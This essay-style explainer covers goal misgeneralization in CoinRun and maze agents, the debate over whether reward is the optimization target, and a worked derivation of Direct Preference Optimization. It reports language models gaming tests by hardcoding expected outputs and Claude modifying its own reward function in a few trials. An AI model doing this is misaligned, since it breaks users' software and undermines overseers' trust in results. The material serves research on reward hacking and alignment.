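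The reward function in CoinRun was correct throughout. It gave the agent 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't have helped. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent got the same reward whether it was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about labelled smiles in 2008, when the concern was that a machine would learn the wrong objective. In CoinRun, the ambiguity affected the policy instead.

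The score alone would have hidden much of this, because a character running to the right often bumps into the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving past it. *CoinRun* suggests that the agent may have scored higher simply because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

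Surprisingly small changes to the training levels fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. This is encouraging if the designers know which two things their training has failed to separate, as they did here because they had arranged it deliberately.

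Langosco and colleagues found other versions of the failure. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. In another maze, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

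These agents are small, and their behaviour doesn't prove that they contain anything like a goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives, such as heading for a tall wall, could explain the same runs, although further tests favoured "move right". They also examined two parts of the CoinRun agent separately and found that the actor, which picks moves, and the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned different proxies. Any description of the agent's objective therefore has to specify which part it refers to.

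### Reward as a target and reward as a tool

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, objected to the assumption on different grounds. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay, he argued that people had misunderstood what reward does in training. In the common methods, the reward for an attempt determines how strongly training reinforces whatever the network did in that attempt. The network's input doesn't have to include the reward. Turner therefore saw reward as a tool for shaping a network, and saw no reason to assume that the network would learn to pursue it.

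He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself. He expected that reinforcement learning would not, in general, produce such agents. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods without an explicit model of the world. The limit matters because Leike and colleagues had also discussed agents that consult the reward model while planning, and reward is the target for those agents, as it is by definition for AIXI.

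Language models then began cheating on tests often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. In a later defence that discusses models from 2025, Turner replied that the critics were confusing gaming a specification with valuing the reward signal for its own sake. He argued that a model that writes the expected outputs straight into its code is gaming the specification, which doesn't show that it values reward. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge Claude, step by step, into modifying its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

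The distinction is sound, but there is little evidence for either side. Turner concedes that the Anthropic experiment covers only tampering, and that nobody knows how to test reliably why a model chose an action. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training text. If a model breaks someone's software to pass a test, its motive makes little immediate difference to that person. The motive would matter later, when a model could get reward without touching the tests.

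Turner also retracted his 2022 argument that a network wouldn't know what reward was early in training, so training couldn't reinforce a desire for it. A language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, partly because models may have learned from human text that clever AIs chase reward. But he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it. He would count himself wrong if a system trained that way, given clear choices across varied tasks, chose to get reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

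Emergent misalignment is also hard to describe as a system learning a slightly wrong objective, particularly if the training changes which character the model plays, as Marks and colleagues suggest.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Even the separate reward model turned out to be optional. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published Direct Preference Optimization, a way to train a language model on human comparisons in one step. It starts from the formula for the best policy under Ziegler and colleagues' penalty, written out in full:

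π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

As before, r is the reward, ρ is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. The new term, Z(x), makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

Nobody can easily compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel:

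r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β × [log(π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x))]

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

The reward no longer appears on the right-hand side of the first line. Training can therefore adjust the policy directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, so that the second line gives a high probability to the answers people chose.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 10% and answer B 20%, and β is 0.5. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so the difference is 0 and the formula predicts that people choose A half the time. If training doubles A to 20% and halves B to 10%, the difference becomes 0.5 × (log 2 − log ½), or 0.69, and the prediction rises to 67%. If two-thirds of raters prefer A, the policy now fits their preferences.

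This shows that an AI can learn from people's judgments without anyone building the objective as a separate component, but not that the objective has gone away. The derivation assumes the same hidden reward as the 2017 experiment, giving each answer a single number and treating all the raters as one noisy person. Anyone with the trained model and the reference model can also calculate the reward that the trained model implies, up to a constant for each prompt. In the example, it is 0.35 for A and −0.35 for B.

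That implied reward can't do everything a separate reward model was supposed to do. Leike and colleagues wanted to inspect the reward model, find its mistakes and check the agent against it. But if developers calculate the reward from the policy, the policy is automatically optimal for that reward, whatever it does. A model that had learned to insult its users would pass this check, just as the twitching creature maximizes the utility of twitching. To find the fault, developers would have to compare the model's answers with new human judgments.
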